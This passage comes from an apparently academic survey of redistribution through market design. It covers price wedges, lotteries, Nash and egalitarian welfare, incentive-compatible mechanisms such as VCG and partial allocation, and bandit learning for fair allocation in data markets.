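At m = 4, the planner's objective is 0.64 at the competitive price, 0.66 with the price floor and 1.00 with the wedge. A seller who sells receives a total of 0.31 under the wedge, up from 0.20 in the unregulated market. But only half of the buyers get the good, down from 80%, and total welfare in dollars falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

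Dworczak and colleagues cap the single price at 1/m. Without the cap, the planner would jump to a price of 1/2 once m passed about 2.6, and every seller, even the most reluctant, would expect to gain from entering the lottery. Such a high price works partly as a lump sum, which is a problem because lump sums attract people who only want the payment.

Hidden information also limits how much any rule can give one side. With m = 1, trade creates gains of 0.25, and sellers get half. A planner who knew everyone's value could give sellers all 0.25. Without that knowledge, the planner can give them at most 0.167, by charging buyers 2/3 and paying sellers 1/3, which lowers the total to 0.222.

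### Wedges, lotteries and the number 2

The general model allows other distributions of values and lets welfare weights differ between people on the same side. The planner must offer everyone on a side the same options, let anyone stay out, balance its budget, and buy exactly as many units as it sells. According to the 2018 paper, the best rule never needs more than two prices per side. A buyer can buy for certain at a high price or enter a lottery for the chance to buy at a lower one. A seller can sell for certain at a low price or enter a lottery for the chance to sell at a higher one. Any money left over goes as a lump sum to the side with the higher average weight.

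The published version, *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021), uses the same tools but limits them differently. The proof in the *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) allows up to two lottery options in the whole market, or one if the planner pays a lump sum. Both could be on the same side of the market, which would then have three prices. The number stays small because any set of options has the same effect as drawing a posted price at random from a list. The planner's objective is an average over that list, and a short list is enough to maximize it while meeting the constraints on two other averages, the quantity traded and the money raised.

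The planner can address inequality between buyers and sellers with a wedge, which is a gap between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive. If everyone on a side has the same weight and buyers' values are uniform, the optimal wedge is the share of buyers who buy, multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the buyers' weight to the sellers'. At m = 4, half of buyers buy and the ratio is 1/4, so the wedge is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If weights also vary among sellers, the competitive price can be best even though sellers are poorer on average. The poorest sellers are the most likely to sell, so they already benefit from the competitive price, while a wedge would lower the price they receive and spread the proceeds over all sellers.

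Rationing addresses inequality among sellers, but it wastes money. Suppose 100 sellers have costs spread evenly from $0 to $10 and the planner wants 20 units. At a price of $2, the 20 sellers with the lowest costs sell, and they gain $1 each on average, or $20 in total. At $3, 30 sellers want to sell and a lottery picks 20 of them. The chosen sellers have an average cost of $1.50, so they gain $30 in total. The planner spends $20 more but sellers gain only $10 more, because the lottery replaces some low-cost sellers with higher-cost ones.

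A lottery is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar matters more than twice as much to the sellers it helps as to the people who would otherwise get the money. Dworczak and colleagues show that this threshold holds even when costs aren't evenly spread. The planner must also be able to infer from sellers' behavior who is poor. If people sell cheaply because they don't care for the good, a high price for sellers won't particularly reach the poor. When the threshold is passed, rationing is best if there are few buyers per seller. The revenue from a wedge would then be tiny once divided among all the sellers, whereas a high price gives the money only to those who sell.

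### Why poor buyers are harder to reach

People willing to sell at a low price tend to be poor, and people willing to buy at a high price tend to be rich. Raising the price sellers receive therefore favors poorer sellers, while lowering the price buyers pay favors richer buyers. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a ride-hailing platform, where cheaper rides would mostly help wealthy people who ride often.

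The published proofs support the claim that a planner who can pay lump sums should never ration buyers at a single price. This is narrower than the 2018 paper's conclusion that such a planner should never ration buyers at all. It can be worthwhile to offer a lottery at a low price alongside a higher price that guarantees the good. The buyers willing to pay the most take the guarantee, which leaves the lottery to those in the middle. Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design*, explains the same pattern for a public agency that hands out identical goods such as houses. The people willing to pay the least get nothing from either option, and only a lump sum can help them.

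Dworczak's version also shows why the planner can't simply ask people how needy they are. Two people with the same willingness to pay but different welfare weights prefer the same options, so both would give whichever answer led to the better deal. All the planner can use is the average weight of the people who would pay a given amount. If willingness to pay is uniform between 0 and 1, the average weight is 1, no group's weight exceeds 2 and each unit costs c, the best price p satisfies

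p = c + (1 − Λ)(1 − p)

where Λ is the average weight of those who buy at that price, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal lump sums. The planner taxes the good if buyers have below-average weights and subsidizes it if they have above-average weights.

This formula also applies to a charge for harm. Suppose a dataset costs nothing to copy, but each purchase does harm worth 0.25, spread evenly over everyone on the platform, so c = 0.25. If the welfare weight falls steadily from 2 for those who would pay nothing to 0 for those who would pay 1, then Λ = 1 − p, and the formula gives p = √c = 0.50. This is twice the harm, so the charge rate α is 2. With no harm, the best price is zero, although most of the revenue from a positive price would come from people with low weights. A small tax would then take as much from the buyers, in weighted terms, as it gave to the few people it priced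 out.

### When lump sums attract people who don't trade

Paying every seller encourages people to register as sellers. The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that a ride-hailing platform could use the gap between what riders pay and what drivers receive to buy insurance for all its drivers, but people might then sign up just for the insurance and bankrupt the scheme. Paying only those who trade doesn't solve this. Dworczak and colleagues point out that a planner could pay someone a huge sum for trading with a tiny probability, which is equivalent to a lump sum if people are risk-neutral.

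They therefore also study a market in which the seller least willing to sell, and the buyer least willing to buy, must gain nothing. In the opening example, this requirement rules out the wedge with a lump sum, and the single price in the table becomes the best rule of any kind. Price controls can then be the right response to inequality between the sides, even if everyone on each side is equally poor.

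This applies to buyers too. If m is below 1/3, meaning that a dollar is worth more than three times as much to buyers as to sellers, the best rule is a price ceiling of 1/(2 − 2m). At m = 1/4, the ceiling is 0.67, below the competitive price of 0.80. A third of the buyers want the good at the ceiling price, but there is only enough for a sixth, so half of those who want it lose the lottery. At the competitive price, a fifth of the buyers would have bought it.

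### Weights that depend on the outcome

In these models the welfare weights are fixed in advance, so a seller's dollar counts m times as much however much money sellers receive. Under the product or the minimum, the weights depend on the outcome, so the planner has to solve for the weights and the outcome together.

The opening example with m = 4 shows the difference. Each side counts as one participant whose utility is its average gain in dollars, and sellers are assumed to receive all the revenue from any wedge. The last column is the fixed weight on sellers that would lead to the same prices.

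| Objective | Buyer price | Seller price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 1.33 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.6 |
| Fixed weight of 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 4 |

In the unregulated market, buyers gain four times as much as sellers, so the weight on sellers under Nash welfare is 4. A planner who fixed the weight at 4 would overcorrect. Sellers would gain more than buyers, and their weight under Nash welfare would fall to 0.57. A fixed weight of 1.33 is consistent with Nash welfare because it leads to an outcome where the Nash weight on sellers is also 1.33.

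These results are for gains in dollars. If we measure gains in utility, which multiplies sellers' gains by 4, maximizing Nash welfare still gives the same prices, because multiplying one side's gains by a constant doesn't change which prices maximize the product. Maximizing the sum now gives the last row. Maximizing the minimum gives the competitive price, since both sides have 0.32 there and no feasible rule gives both more. Sellers get little money from the market, but they value it so highly that they count as no worse off than buyers. Whether the egalitarian planner helps the poor side depends on whether gains are counted in dollars or utility, and a planner worried about poverty would probably want to count dollars.

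Hidden information reduces egalitarian welfare more when welfare is measured by individuals rather than averages. If the planner knew everyone's value, it could divide the total gain of 0.40 so that each person got 0.20. Without that knowledge, someone who doesn't trade gets only the lump sum, so the planner has to make the lump sum as large as possible. It charges buyers 0.60 and pays sellers 0.10, the prices a profit-maximizing monopolist would choose. It can then give everyone a lump sum of 0.10, which leaves the worst-off with half of what they could get under full information.

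### Goods instead of money

Governments often help people with housing, food or care instead of cash. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2024) studies a planner who can offer subsidized versions of a good but can't close the private market. People must choose between a subsidized version and buying privately, as tenants of public housing usually do. The planner should intervene if and only if the highest welfare weight among consumers exceeds the cost of public funds, which is the value of a dollar in its best other use. When the poor demand less of the good, the best program can include a free basic version for the poorest and partial subsidies for people in the middle, while the richest buy privately.

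Food stamps are different because people can spend their own money on top of them. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026) shows that this makes the condition for intervening stricter. A subsidy meant for people with low demand also reaches everyone with higher demand, since they can take the subsidized amount and buy the rest. The planner should therefore intervene only if, for some level of demand, the average welfare weight of everyone at or above that level exceeds the cost of public funds.

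Suppose consumers with low, medium and high demand are equally common and have welfare weights of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4, and that the cost of public funds is 1.2. If the planner can ban topping up, it should intervene, because the low-demand group's weight is above 1.2. If it can't, it should do nothing, because the average weight is below 1.2 for all three groups together (1.0), for the upper two (0.7) and for the highest (0.4). The weights might be reversed for disability care, with 1.6 for the highest-demand group. Being able to ban topping up would then make no difference.

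Kang and Watt also find that greater inequality can justify less redistribution. When people with low demand have the highest weights and can top up, spreading the weights further apart around the same average lowers the optimal amount, because more of the subsidy goes to people with low weights. A data platform that gave away a basic dataset to help small firms would have this problem unless it could stop large firms from taking the free data and buying more.

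The planner may also be able to use information that others hold. In *Redistributive allocation mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2024), the planner can't see what people would pay but can see a label attached to each person, and the welfare weights can depend on both. In *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2026) ask how a planner should divide buyers into groups when a monopolist can charge each group a different price. Their condition is that a price cut is worth more to the planner when it goes to buyers with a lower willingness to pay. That makes sense if people offer little because they are poor rather than because they don't want the good.

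Suppose a monopolist sells a good that costs nothing to make. Ten people would pay up to $1, ten up to $2 and ten up to $3. If they are all in one group, the monopolist charges $2 and earns $40, and buyers gain $10. To maximize buyers' total gain, the planner can put the ten $1 buyers in a group with five of the $2 buyers and five of the $3 buyers. The monopolist can do no better than charge this group $1 and the other ten people $2. It still earns $40, and buyers now gain $20, but $15 of that gain goes to the $3 buyers.

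A planner who gives absolute priority to buyers willing to pay less puts the $1 and $2 buyers in one group and the $3 buyers in another. The first group pays $1 and the second pays $3. The $2 buyers now gain $10 instead of $5, the $3 buyers gain nothing, and the monopolist earns $50. Augias and colleagues call its extra profit a "redistributive rent". Their model also covers planners with milder preferences, including planners who add up a concave function of each buyer's gain, such as its square root. Such a planner's weights do depend on the outcome, as they do for CES welfare with ρ below 1.

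A regulator can enforce a division like this without seeing the groups. Augias and colleagues prove that monitoring how many people pay each price is enough, because no other grouping with the same prices would earn the seller more.

### Should the income tax do this instead?

Many economists would object to all of these interventions because they think redistribution should be done through the income tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz gave the classic argument in 1976. Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, and how much they work doesn't affect which goods they prefer. Then a government with a well-designed income tax gains nothing by also taxing or subsidizing particular goods, whatever its welfare weights. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the argument to legal rules in 1994.

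The reasoning is the same as for pollution taxes. Suppose a price control is worth $1,000 more to someone who earns $50,000 than to someone who earns $60,000. The control discourages people from earning the extra $10,000 as much as a $1,000 tax on that income would, and it also distorts the market for the good. Replacing the control with the tax could therefore leave everyone better off.

One reply is that the planner may not control the income tax. A city housing department doesn't set it, and neither does a platform, and a government may lack the votes to change it. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, go further and let a single planner choose both the income tax and the rules of the market. If people also differ in their tastes, they find that the income tax is enough when three conditions hold:

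- People with the same earning ability but different tastes value an extra dollar equally.
- Welfare weights depend on earning ability and not on tastes.
- Tastes and earning ability are statistically independent.

If any of these conditions fails, the argument for leaving markets alone fails too. Consider two people who earn the same low income, one of whom needs expensive medical care. The income tax treats them alike, though an extra dollar is worth more to the one who is ill. A subsidy for basic care can give that person more help because the other uses little of it. In a model where everyone needs a minimum amount of money for other things, Doligalski and colleagues find that the planner should subsidize small quantities of such a good and tax large ones, which only people with earnings can afford. A small subsidy leads some people to buy slightly too much, but that loss is negligible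 compared with the gain to people who were going without.

If one of the last two conditions fails, the planner should tax goods whose buyers have low weights on average and subsidize goods whose buyers have high weights. Sometimes it should even lower the income tax on high earners. This gives them less reason to cut their earnings to qualify for help, so the planner can offer low earners a lower price.

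The three conditions are so strict that, in theory, some intervention would nearly always be an improvement, but the improvement could be very small. Craig and colleagues estimate that accounting for distribution changes the best carbon tax in the United States by about half a percent. This suggests that the income tax can achieve most of the desired redistribution in at least one important market. A government that wants to redistribute by intervening in a market should therefore be able to say what people's purchases reveal about their needs that their incomes don't.

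### Does equality between firms matter?

Most of this research is about people, for whom a welfare weight has a clear meaning. Dworczak describes it as the social value of giving someone a dollar, which can be higher because the person is poor, ill or otherwise disadvantaged. In a data market, the participants are firms. A firm doesn't experience hardship itself, and a dollar it receives ends up with its owners, workers or customers. The natural weight for a firm is therefore an average of the weights of the people who eventually get the money.

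That average may have little to do with the firm's size or profits. Suppose a pension fund for nurses owns large firm A and a billionaire owns small firm B. Equalizing the firms' profits would move money from the nurses to the billionaire. A planner maximizing the product or the minimum of the two firms' utilities would count this as progress.

Unlike people, firms can also divide and merge. With free transfers, A and B each get 0.55 of their total of 1.10. If A sets up a subsidiary that does nothing, the total is split equally among three firms, which get 0.37 each. A's owners now have 0.73 and B's have 0.37, although nothing real has changed. Total welfare stays at 1.10 however the owners arrange their companies.

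There are still good reasons to protect small firms. A market with more competitors may have lower prices, and a bankruptcy can cost employees their jobs. Some firms are hardly distinct from a person or a family, like the farmers who share limited water in Shilov and colleagues' example. But these are all reasons to care about the people affected, and a regulator could consider the effects on them directly. Equality between firms seems to matter morally only as a rough proxy for those effects.

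The price someone will pay or accept is probably a poor proxy for need in data markets, and hidden information makes it worse. Someone who sells a kidney cheaply is likely to be poor, but a firm that offers little for a dataset may have no use for it. The firm's behavior in the market then reveals almost nothing about whether its owners or workers need help, so the case for lotteries and rationing largely disappears.

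## Can the charges be set when buyers misreport or do not yet know their values?

A platform can ask firms what they gain and lose, but firms will misreport if they benefit from it, and a firm that has never used a dataset may not know what it is worth. Both problems have fairly good solutions for total welfare, but most known solutions for Nash and egalitarian welfare cover only special cases.

### Paying for the loss to others

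In the two-buyer example, the wide bundle gives firm A a utility of 1.00 and firm B 0.10, the medium bundle gives them 0.65 and 0.30, and the small bundle gives each 0.40. Suppose the platform doesn't know these utilities, so it asks each firm to report its own and picks the bundle with the highest reported total. If reports were free, B would exaggerate its dislike of the wide bundle.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment removes the temptation to misreport by charging each firm for the loss its presence causes the others. B would have 0.40 without A but has only 0.10 when A gets the wide bundle, so A pays 0.30. B pays nothing, because A would get the wide bundle even without B.

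A's utility after payment is its true value for the chosen bundle, plus B's reported value for it, minus 0.40. A can't affect the 0.40, so it wants the bundle that maximizes the sum of its true value and B's report. The platform picks that bundle if A is honest. The same reasoning applies to B. If B exaggerated enough to get the medium bundle chosen, it would gain 0.20 but pay the 0.35 that A loses.

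The planner can also give the firms different weights, as long as it fixes the weights in advance. If B has twice A's weight, the three bundles score 1.20, 1.25 and 1.20, so the planner chooses the medium one. A then pays 0.20, twice B's loss, as it would under a charge rate of 2.

### Why honesty favors sums

In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that little else is possible under the following conditions.

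- There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and each of them is chosen for some reports.
- A participant's value for each outcome can be any real number, whatever the values for the other outcomes.
- Utility is quasi-linear, and honesty is a dominant strategy.
- The rule doesn't use lotteries.

*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) states that the rule must then maximize a weighted sum of reported values, minus a fixed penalty for each outcome. The weights can't depend on the reports, which is a problem for Nash and egalitarian welfare because their weights depend on people's utilities.

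The small and medium bundles are enough to show the conflict. For a given report from B, A's payment can depend only on which bundle A gets, because if two reports got A the same bundle at different payments, A would always submit the one with the lower payment. Let d be how much more A pays for the medium bundle than for the small one.

1. With A's true values, the product is highest for the medium bundle. A values it at 0.25 more than the small one, so A is willing to be honest only if d is at most 0.25.
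2. Suppose A's values were 2.00, 1.70 and 1.40 instead. The product would be highest for the small bundle, at 0.56 against 0.51 for the medium one. A would value the medium bundle at 0.30 more, so it would be honest only if d were at least 0.30.

No d satisfies both conditions. The minimum has the same problem, because it favors the small bundle at A's true values, which requires d to be at least 0.25. If A's values were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, it would favor the medium bundle, which requires d to be at most 0.20. The sum avoids the conflict because it depends only on the difference between A's values for two bundles, and A compares that same difference with the difference in price.

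Roberts's theorem doesn't strictly cover the product, because it allows negative values, for which the product makes little sense. Mishra and Sen prove a similar result that does apply: if a participant's values can be anything in an open interval, such as between 0 and 1, and the rule treats all outcomes alike, an honest rule must still maximize a weighted sum. An honest rule that favors particular outcomes need not maximize a weighted sum, and they give a counterexample with two participants and three outcomes.

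Marchant and Mishra point out in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that more rules are honest when there are only two outcomes. Majority voting is one example. But the product and the minimum still fail, because the argument above used only two bundles. Dropping quasi-linear utility may not help either. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to a class of other utilities, if participation is voluntary and nobody receives a subsidy. The rule must then maximize a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay, again with possible adjustments for particular outcomes.

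The more promising way out is to assume more about what participants want. For example, someone who cares only about their own bundle must value two outcomes equally if they get the same bundle in both. It isn't fully known how far the theorem applies in such cases. In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, Dobzinski and Nisan offer a new proof, partly in the hope that it will help extend the result to combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for bundles of goods.

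### Throwing goods away instead of charging money

Suppose A and B divide one unit of computing time and one of storage. As in the earlier example of a Fisher market, A values them at 3 and 1 per unit, B values them at 4 and 2, and each has a budget of 1. The equilibrium maximizes Nash welfare and gives A a utility of 2.25 and B a utility of 3. But if the platform calculates the equilibrium from the buyers' reports, B can gain by claiming to value computing time 2.9 times as much as storage instead of twice as much. This raises the price of computing time, so A's budget buys 67% of it instead of 75%. B gets the rest, and its true utility rises to 3.31.

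Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, prevent this without using money. Their partial allocation mechanism calculates the Nash-optimal allocation from the reports, then lets each person keep only a fraction of their bundle and discards the rest. For person i, this fraction is

(product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent)

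It works because i's final utility is the fraction times i's true value for the bundle. Multiplying the numerator by that value gives the product of everyone's utilities, calculated from i's true values and the others' reported ones. The mechanism maximizes this product if i is honest, and i can't affect the denominator. Taking logarithms gives the VCG argument again, with discarded goods in place of money.

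In the example, B's utility would be 6 without A and is 3 with A, so A keeps half of its bundle. A's utility would be 4 without B and is 2.25 with B, so B keeps 56% of its bundle. If B reports honestly, its final utility is 1.688. If B exaggerated as before, it would get a better bundle but keep only 50% of it, for a utility of 1.669.

With one good and n people of equal weight, everyone's Nash-optimal share is 1/n. If one person left, each of the other n − 1 would get 1/(n − 1), so that person's presence multiplies each of the others' utilities by (n − 1)/n. The fraction everyone keeps is therefore

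((n − 1)/n)^(n−1)

This fraction is 1/2 for two people, who would each end up with a quarter of the good. It is 4/9 for three people and about 0.39 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. Cole and colleagues prove that when people have equal weights and doubling a bundle doubles its value, everyone gets at least 1/e of their Nash-optimal utility, however many goods there are.

Partial allocation is not worth using for a single good, since an equal split needs no reports. An equal split is also better for both people in the computing example, giving A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 3. Partial allocation is more useful when tastes differ widely. If A wanted only computing time and B only storage, neither would reduce the other's utility, so each would keep all of the good they wanted, while an equal split would give them only half of it.

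No honest mechanism of this kind can guarantee each of n people more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash-optimal utility, which is 3/4 for two people and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Cole and colleagues prove this using people who each have a different favorite good and share the remaining goods. Anyone could claim more of the shared goods by pretending to have no favorite. An honest mechanism has to give everyone at least as much as they would get by lying, and there aren't enough goods for that.

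When many people want each good, much less waste is necessary. Cole and colleagues give a second mechanism for additive values. Its guarantee depends on the equilibrium prices when everyone has a budget of 1. If every price is at least 10, everyone gets at least 10/11 of their Nash-optimal utility. One motivating case is Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 state firms.

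These mechanisms could suit exclusive licences or advertising slots. They don't work in a market where buyers harm each other, because they rely on people caring only about their own bundles.

### Living with strategic bids

A planner could also accept some misreporting and ask how much it reduces Nash welfare. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) bounds this loss in Fisher markets. If utilities are linear and everyone reports strategically, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean, but in some markets an equilibrium achieves no more than about 69%. When buyers need goods in fixed proportions, the guaranteed fraction is inversely proportional to the number of buyers.

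A simpler mechanism, Trading Post, does better. Buyers divide their budgets among the goods themselves, and each good is split in proportion to what they spent on it. This guarantees half of the highest Nash welfare for any concave utilities, and nearly all of it when buyers need goods in fixed proportions. Brânzei and colleagues explain that a buyer who changes a bid in Trading Post can't change how others spend their money. A false report in the Fisher market can, and it can even change the price of a good that the buyer doesn't end up buying.

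| Method | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher market, both honest | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Fisher market, only B exaggerates | 2.02 | 3.31 |
| Partial allocation | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| Trading Post, both strategic | 2.02 | 3.03 |
| Even split | 2.00 | 3.00 |

In this example, Trading Post achieves 95% of the highest geometric mean and wastes nothing. But buyers have to find the equilibrium, while under partial allocation they only have to report their values truthfully.

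### When the secret is a single number

Honest reports are easier to get when each buyer's private information is one number. Goel and Plaut use this in a setting where a planner allocates a single divisible good, such as water, to maximize CES welfare in the value of what people receive, with ρ between 0 and 1. Their rising price schedule leads to the welfare-maximizing allocation only if buyers take the schedule as given. In the earlier example with ρ = 1/2, buyers A, B and C value water at 1, 2 and 6 per unit, and C has a utility of 2 after payment. If C bought as if its value were 4, the schedule's prices would fall and C's utility would rise to 2.29.

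Their mechanism for getting honest reports gives each buyer the CES-optimal share for the reported values, but it charges differently. Each buyer pays for every extra drop at the lowest report that would have won it. A buyer who reports too high a value would buy extra drops for more than they are worth, and one who reports too low a value would miss drops that cost less than they are worth. C pays 1.30 for its two thirds of a unit, compared with 2 under the schedule. Total revenue in this example falls by about a third, from 2.28 to 1.55. Goel and Plaut prove that no other payment rule gets honest reports with the same allocation, apart from adding constants to the payments.

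This approach requires that reporting a higher value never reduces a buyer's share. Maximizing egalitarian welfare gives less water to buyers who value it more, so everyone would claim to value it little, and no payments can prevent this. Maximizing Nash welfare gives everyone the same amount whatever they report, so the platform doesn't need to ask buyers for their values.

### Who says how large the harm is?

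To set Hossain and Chen's charge, the platform has to estimate the harm each purchase does. If it asked the victims, they would exaggerate the harm. In the two-buyer example with α = 1, B could claim that the wide bundle harms it by 0.44 instead of 0.30. A would still buy the bundle, and B would end up with 0.54 instead of 0.40. If the platform asked A, A would say that its purchase does no harm.

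Under VCG payments, both firms report honestly, but only because A's payment goes to the platform instead of to B. A ends up with 0.70, B with 0.10 and the platform with 0.30. Total welfare is no lower than if B were compensated, provided it includes the platform's revenue. But Nash welfare, the product of the firms' utilities, falls from 0.28 to 0.07, and egalitarian welfare, the smaller of the two utilities, falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The platform could pay B a fixed sum, but the sum couldn't depend on the harm B reports.

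Hossain and Chen leave open how to design mechanisms that elicit honest reports of harm, or how to predict harm well. They point to work on peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Peer prediction may work for harm that several firms can observe, such as a fall in prices across an industry, but it seems less suited to harm that only the victim can see.

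### Buyers who learn by buying

For buyers who don't yet know their values, Hossain and Chen model a market that repeats for T rounds, as when firms buy new weather data every month. They treat each buyer as facing a multi-armed bandit, a standard learning model in which someone repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new options against repeating those that have done well. Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best option.

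Suppose each buyer's own regret is at most R(T), counting the charge for harm but not the harm suffered. Total welfare over all rounds then falls short of its maximum by at most

2nT(1 − α) + 2TΔ + nR(T)

where n is the number of buyers and Δ measures the errors in the platform's harm estimates. With 100 buyers, accurate estimates and α = 0.9, the bound per round is 20 plus the average cost of learning. The first term is twice as large as in the market without learning, because buyers may also do harm while experimenting and pay for only part of it.

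Learning can be slow because a buyer choosing among ten datasets has 1,024 possible orders, and the regret of a standard method grows with the square root of that number times T. Hossain and Chen propose a method that groups orders with similar datasets. Their method has much lower regret if the value of an order falls steadily as the order differs more from the buyer's best one, but it does no better in the worst case.

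They advise the platform to start with a low α and raise it as buyers learn, keeping 1 − α in line with the average regret per round. If total regret grows like √T, α could be about 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000. But the bound is always lowest at α = 1, so the argument shows only that a low initial rate adds little loss compared with what buyers lose anyway while learning. A better reason to start low may be that the platform's estimates of harm are also poor at first.

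The proof doesn't carry over to a product or a minimum. The proof splits total welfare into a separate term for each buyer by counting each harm against the buyer who causes it, as in the market without learning. With a product, it matters who suffers the harm. If two buyers have utilities of 0.5 each and a third party's experiment shifts 0.4 from one to the other, the sum stays at 1 but the product falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The best α can also depend on the buyers' utilities, which nobody knows yet, so the platform would have to learn α while the buyers learn their values.

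### Learning to maximize a product

The closest results are about a planner who makes all the choices. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) considers a planner who picks one of several options in each round and sees the utility, between 0 and 1, that it gives each of N people. Over T rounds, the lowest achievable total regret for the geometric mean of their expected utilities grows like T^((N−1)/N). After a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret is about 0.001 for two people but 0.25 for ten.

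The difficulty comes from people with almost no utility. If nine people have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the tenth has 0.001 instead, the mean is 0.50. A tiny error in estimating one person's utility can therefore cause a large error in Nash welfare.

Earlier work used the plain product of utilities, for which regret grows only like √T. After a million rounds, that is about 0.001 per round, which is a much smaller number. But if ten people have utilities of 0.5 each, their product is also only about 0.001, so the planner could lose all of it and still meet the guarantee. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) also uses the plain product, in a setting where several agents learn with limited communication.

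Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can make average regret shrink to zero if utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round and the planner sees only the results of the option it chose. If the planner also sees the results every other option would have produced, which a platform rarely can, regret grows like √T again.

Other research treats each round as a person, such as a patient in a drug trial. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) defines Nash regret as the average reward of the best option minus the geometric mean of the expected rewards over all T rounds. With k options, its method keeps Nash regret to about √(k log T / T).

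Suppose one drug has an average benefit of 0.8 and another 0.2, and a trial has 100 patients. Ten of the first 20 patients, chosen at random, get the worse drug, and everyone else gets the better one. Each of the first 20 has an expected benefit of 0.5. Nash regret is 0.07 if we calculate it from patients' expected benefits, and 0.10 if we use the average benefit of the drug each patient actually got. Only the first calculation takes into account the fair chance that each patient had, in line with Diamond's argument about coin tosses.

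*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) shows that the stricter measure can also fall at a rate of about √(k/T), both on average and with high probability. This is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, because the geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average and no method can guarantee a faster rate for the ordinary average. The result requires every option to have an average reward above zero, because choosing an option with an average of zero in even one round would make the whole product zero.

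The constants are large, though. With 100,000 rounds, Ghosh's method as stated would have to try every option more than 43,000 times before it stopped exploring. With ten options, it would spend all 100,000 rounds exploring, so the result is more informative about the very long run than about a platform with a few years of monthly sales.

Learning is easier if rewards depend linearly on d features of each option. When the number of options may be unlimited, *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) obtained a bound of order d^(5/4)/√T, and *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) lowered it to d/√T, again ignoring logarithms. With 16 features, the improvement is a factor of two. These results may not help much with data buyers, because Hossain and Chen consider linear values too strong an assumption for datasets that overlap.

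### Fair every day, or fair over time?

When the same people return, the planner can maximize the product of their utilities in each round or the product of their average utilities over many rounds. Suppose two drivers compete every day for one place in a fast lane. Each driver's trip is urgent with probability 1/2, independently of the other's, and the place is worth 5 to a driver whose trip is urgent and 1 otherwise. To maximize the product of expected utilities each day, the planner has to toss a coin, however urgent the trips are, and each driver gets 1.5 per day on average. Giving the place to the driver with the more urgent trip, with a coin toss for ties, maximizes the product of their long-run averages and raises each driver's average to 2.

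The planner still has to find out whose trip is urgent. If there were only one day, both drivers would claim that theirs was. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem by Aanund Hylland that, without money, a rule that gives people no reason to lie and always leads to Pareto optimal outcomes has to let a randomly chosen person decide, which is little better than a coin toss.

Karma economies avoid this problem by repeating the allocation. Every driver receives tokens that can't be bought or sold, and bids some of them for a place in the fast lane. The highest bidders get in and pay, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the tokens among all drivers. Drivers who exaggerate their urgency today have fewer tokens for their next urgent trip. Elokda and colleagues show that, under natural conditions, the equilibrium maximizes long-run Nash welfare.

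Tokens, like budgets in a Fisher market, have no other use, so a driver's bids show on which days the lane matters most to them, but not whether it matters more to them than to other drivers. Tolls would favor people who can pay more, which is why some Americans call tolled express lanes "Lexus lanes".

Tokens work less well for people who need something only once, because they gain nothing by saving them. Tokens also require reliable identities, since people could get extra tokens by opening extra accounts. A data platform could use tokens to allocate exclusive slots that firms want every week, but ordinary datasets aren't scarce. Tokens could also limit how much harm each firm does to its rivals, but the platform would still have to estimate that harm to decide how many tokens to charge for each purchase.

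## How much total welfare is lost by maximising the product or the minimum?

The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total welfare that a planner gives up by maximizing another objective. In the example of the two data buyers, the wide bundle gives the highest total welfare, 1.10. Maximizing the product selects the medium bundle, which gives a total of 0.95, so the price of fairness is 0.15/1.10, or 14%. Maximizing the minimum selects the small bundle, which gives a total of 0.80, so the price of fairness is 27%. If A can pay B freely, both prices are zero, because the wide bundle is then best under every objective.

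Maximising the sum leaves B with 0.10 when B could have had 0.40, so the planner gives up 75% of the highest possible minimum. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) call this loss the price of efficiency in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*. They work out how large this loss and the loss of total welfare from fairer objectives can get when participants can't pay each other.

### The worst case

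Their main result makes two assumptions. The first is that any average of two feasible lists of utilities is also feasible, which is true if the planner can use lotteries. The second is that everyone's best possible utility is the same, meaning the utility they would have if the planner cared only about them. With n participants, maximizing the product then loses at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

of the highest total, and maximizing the minimum loses at most

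1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

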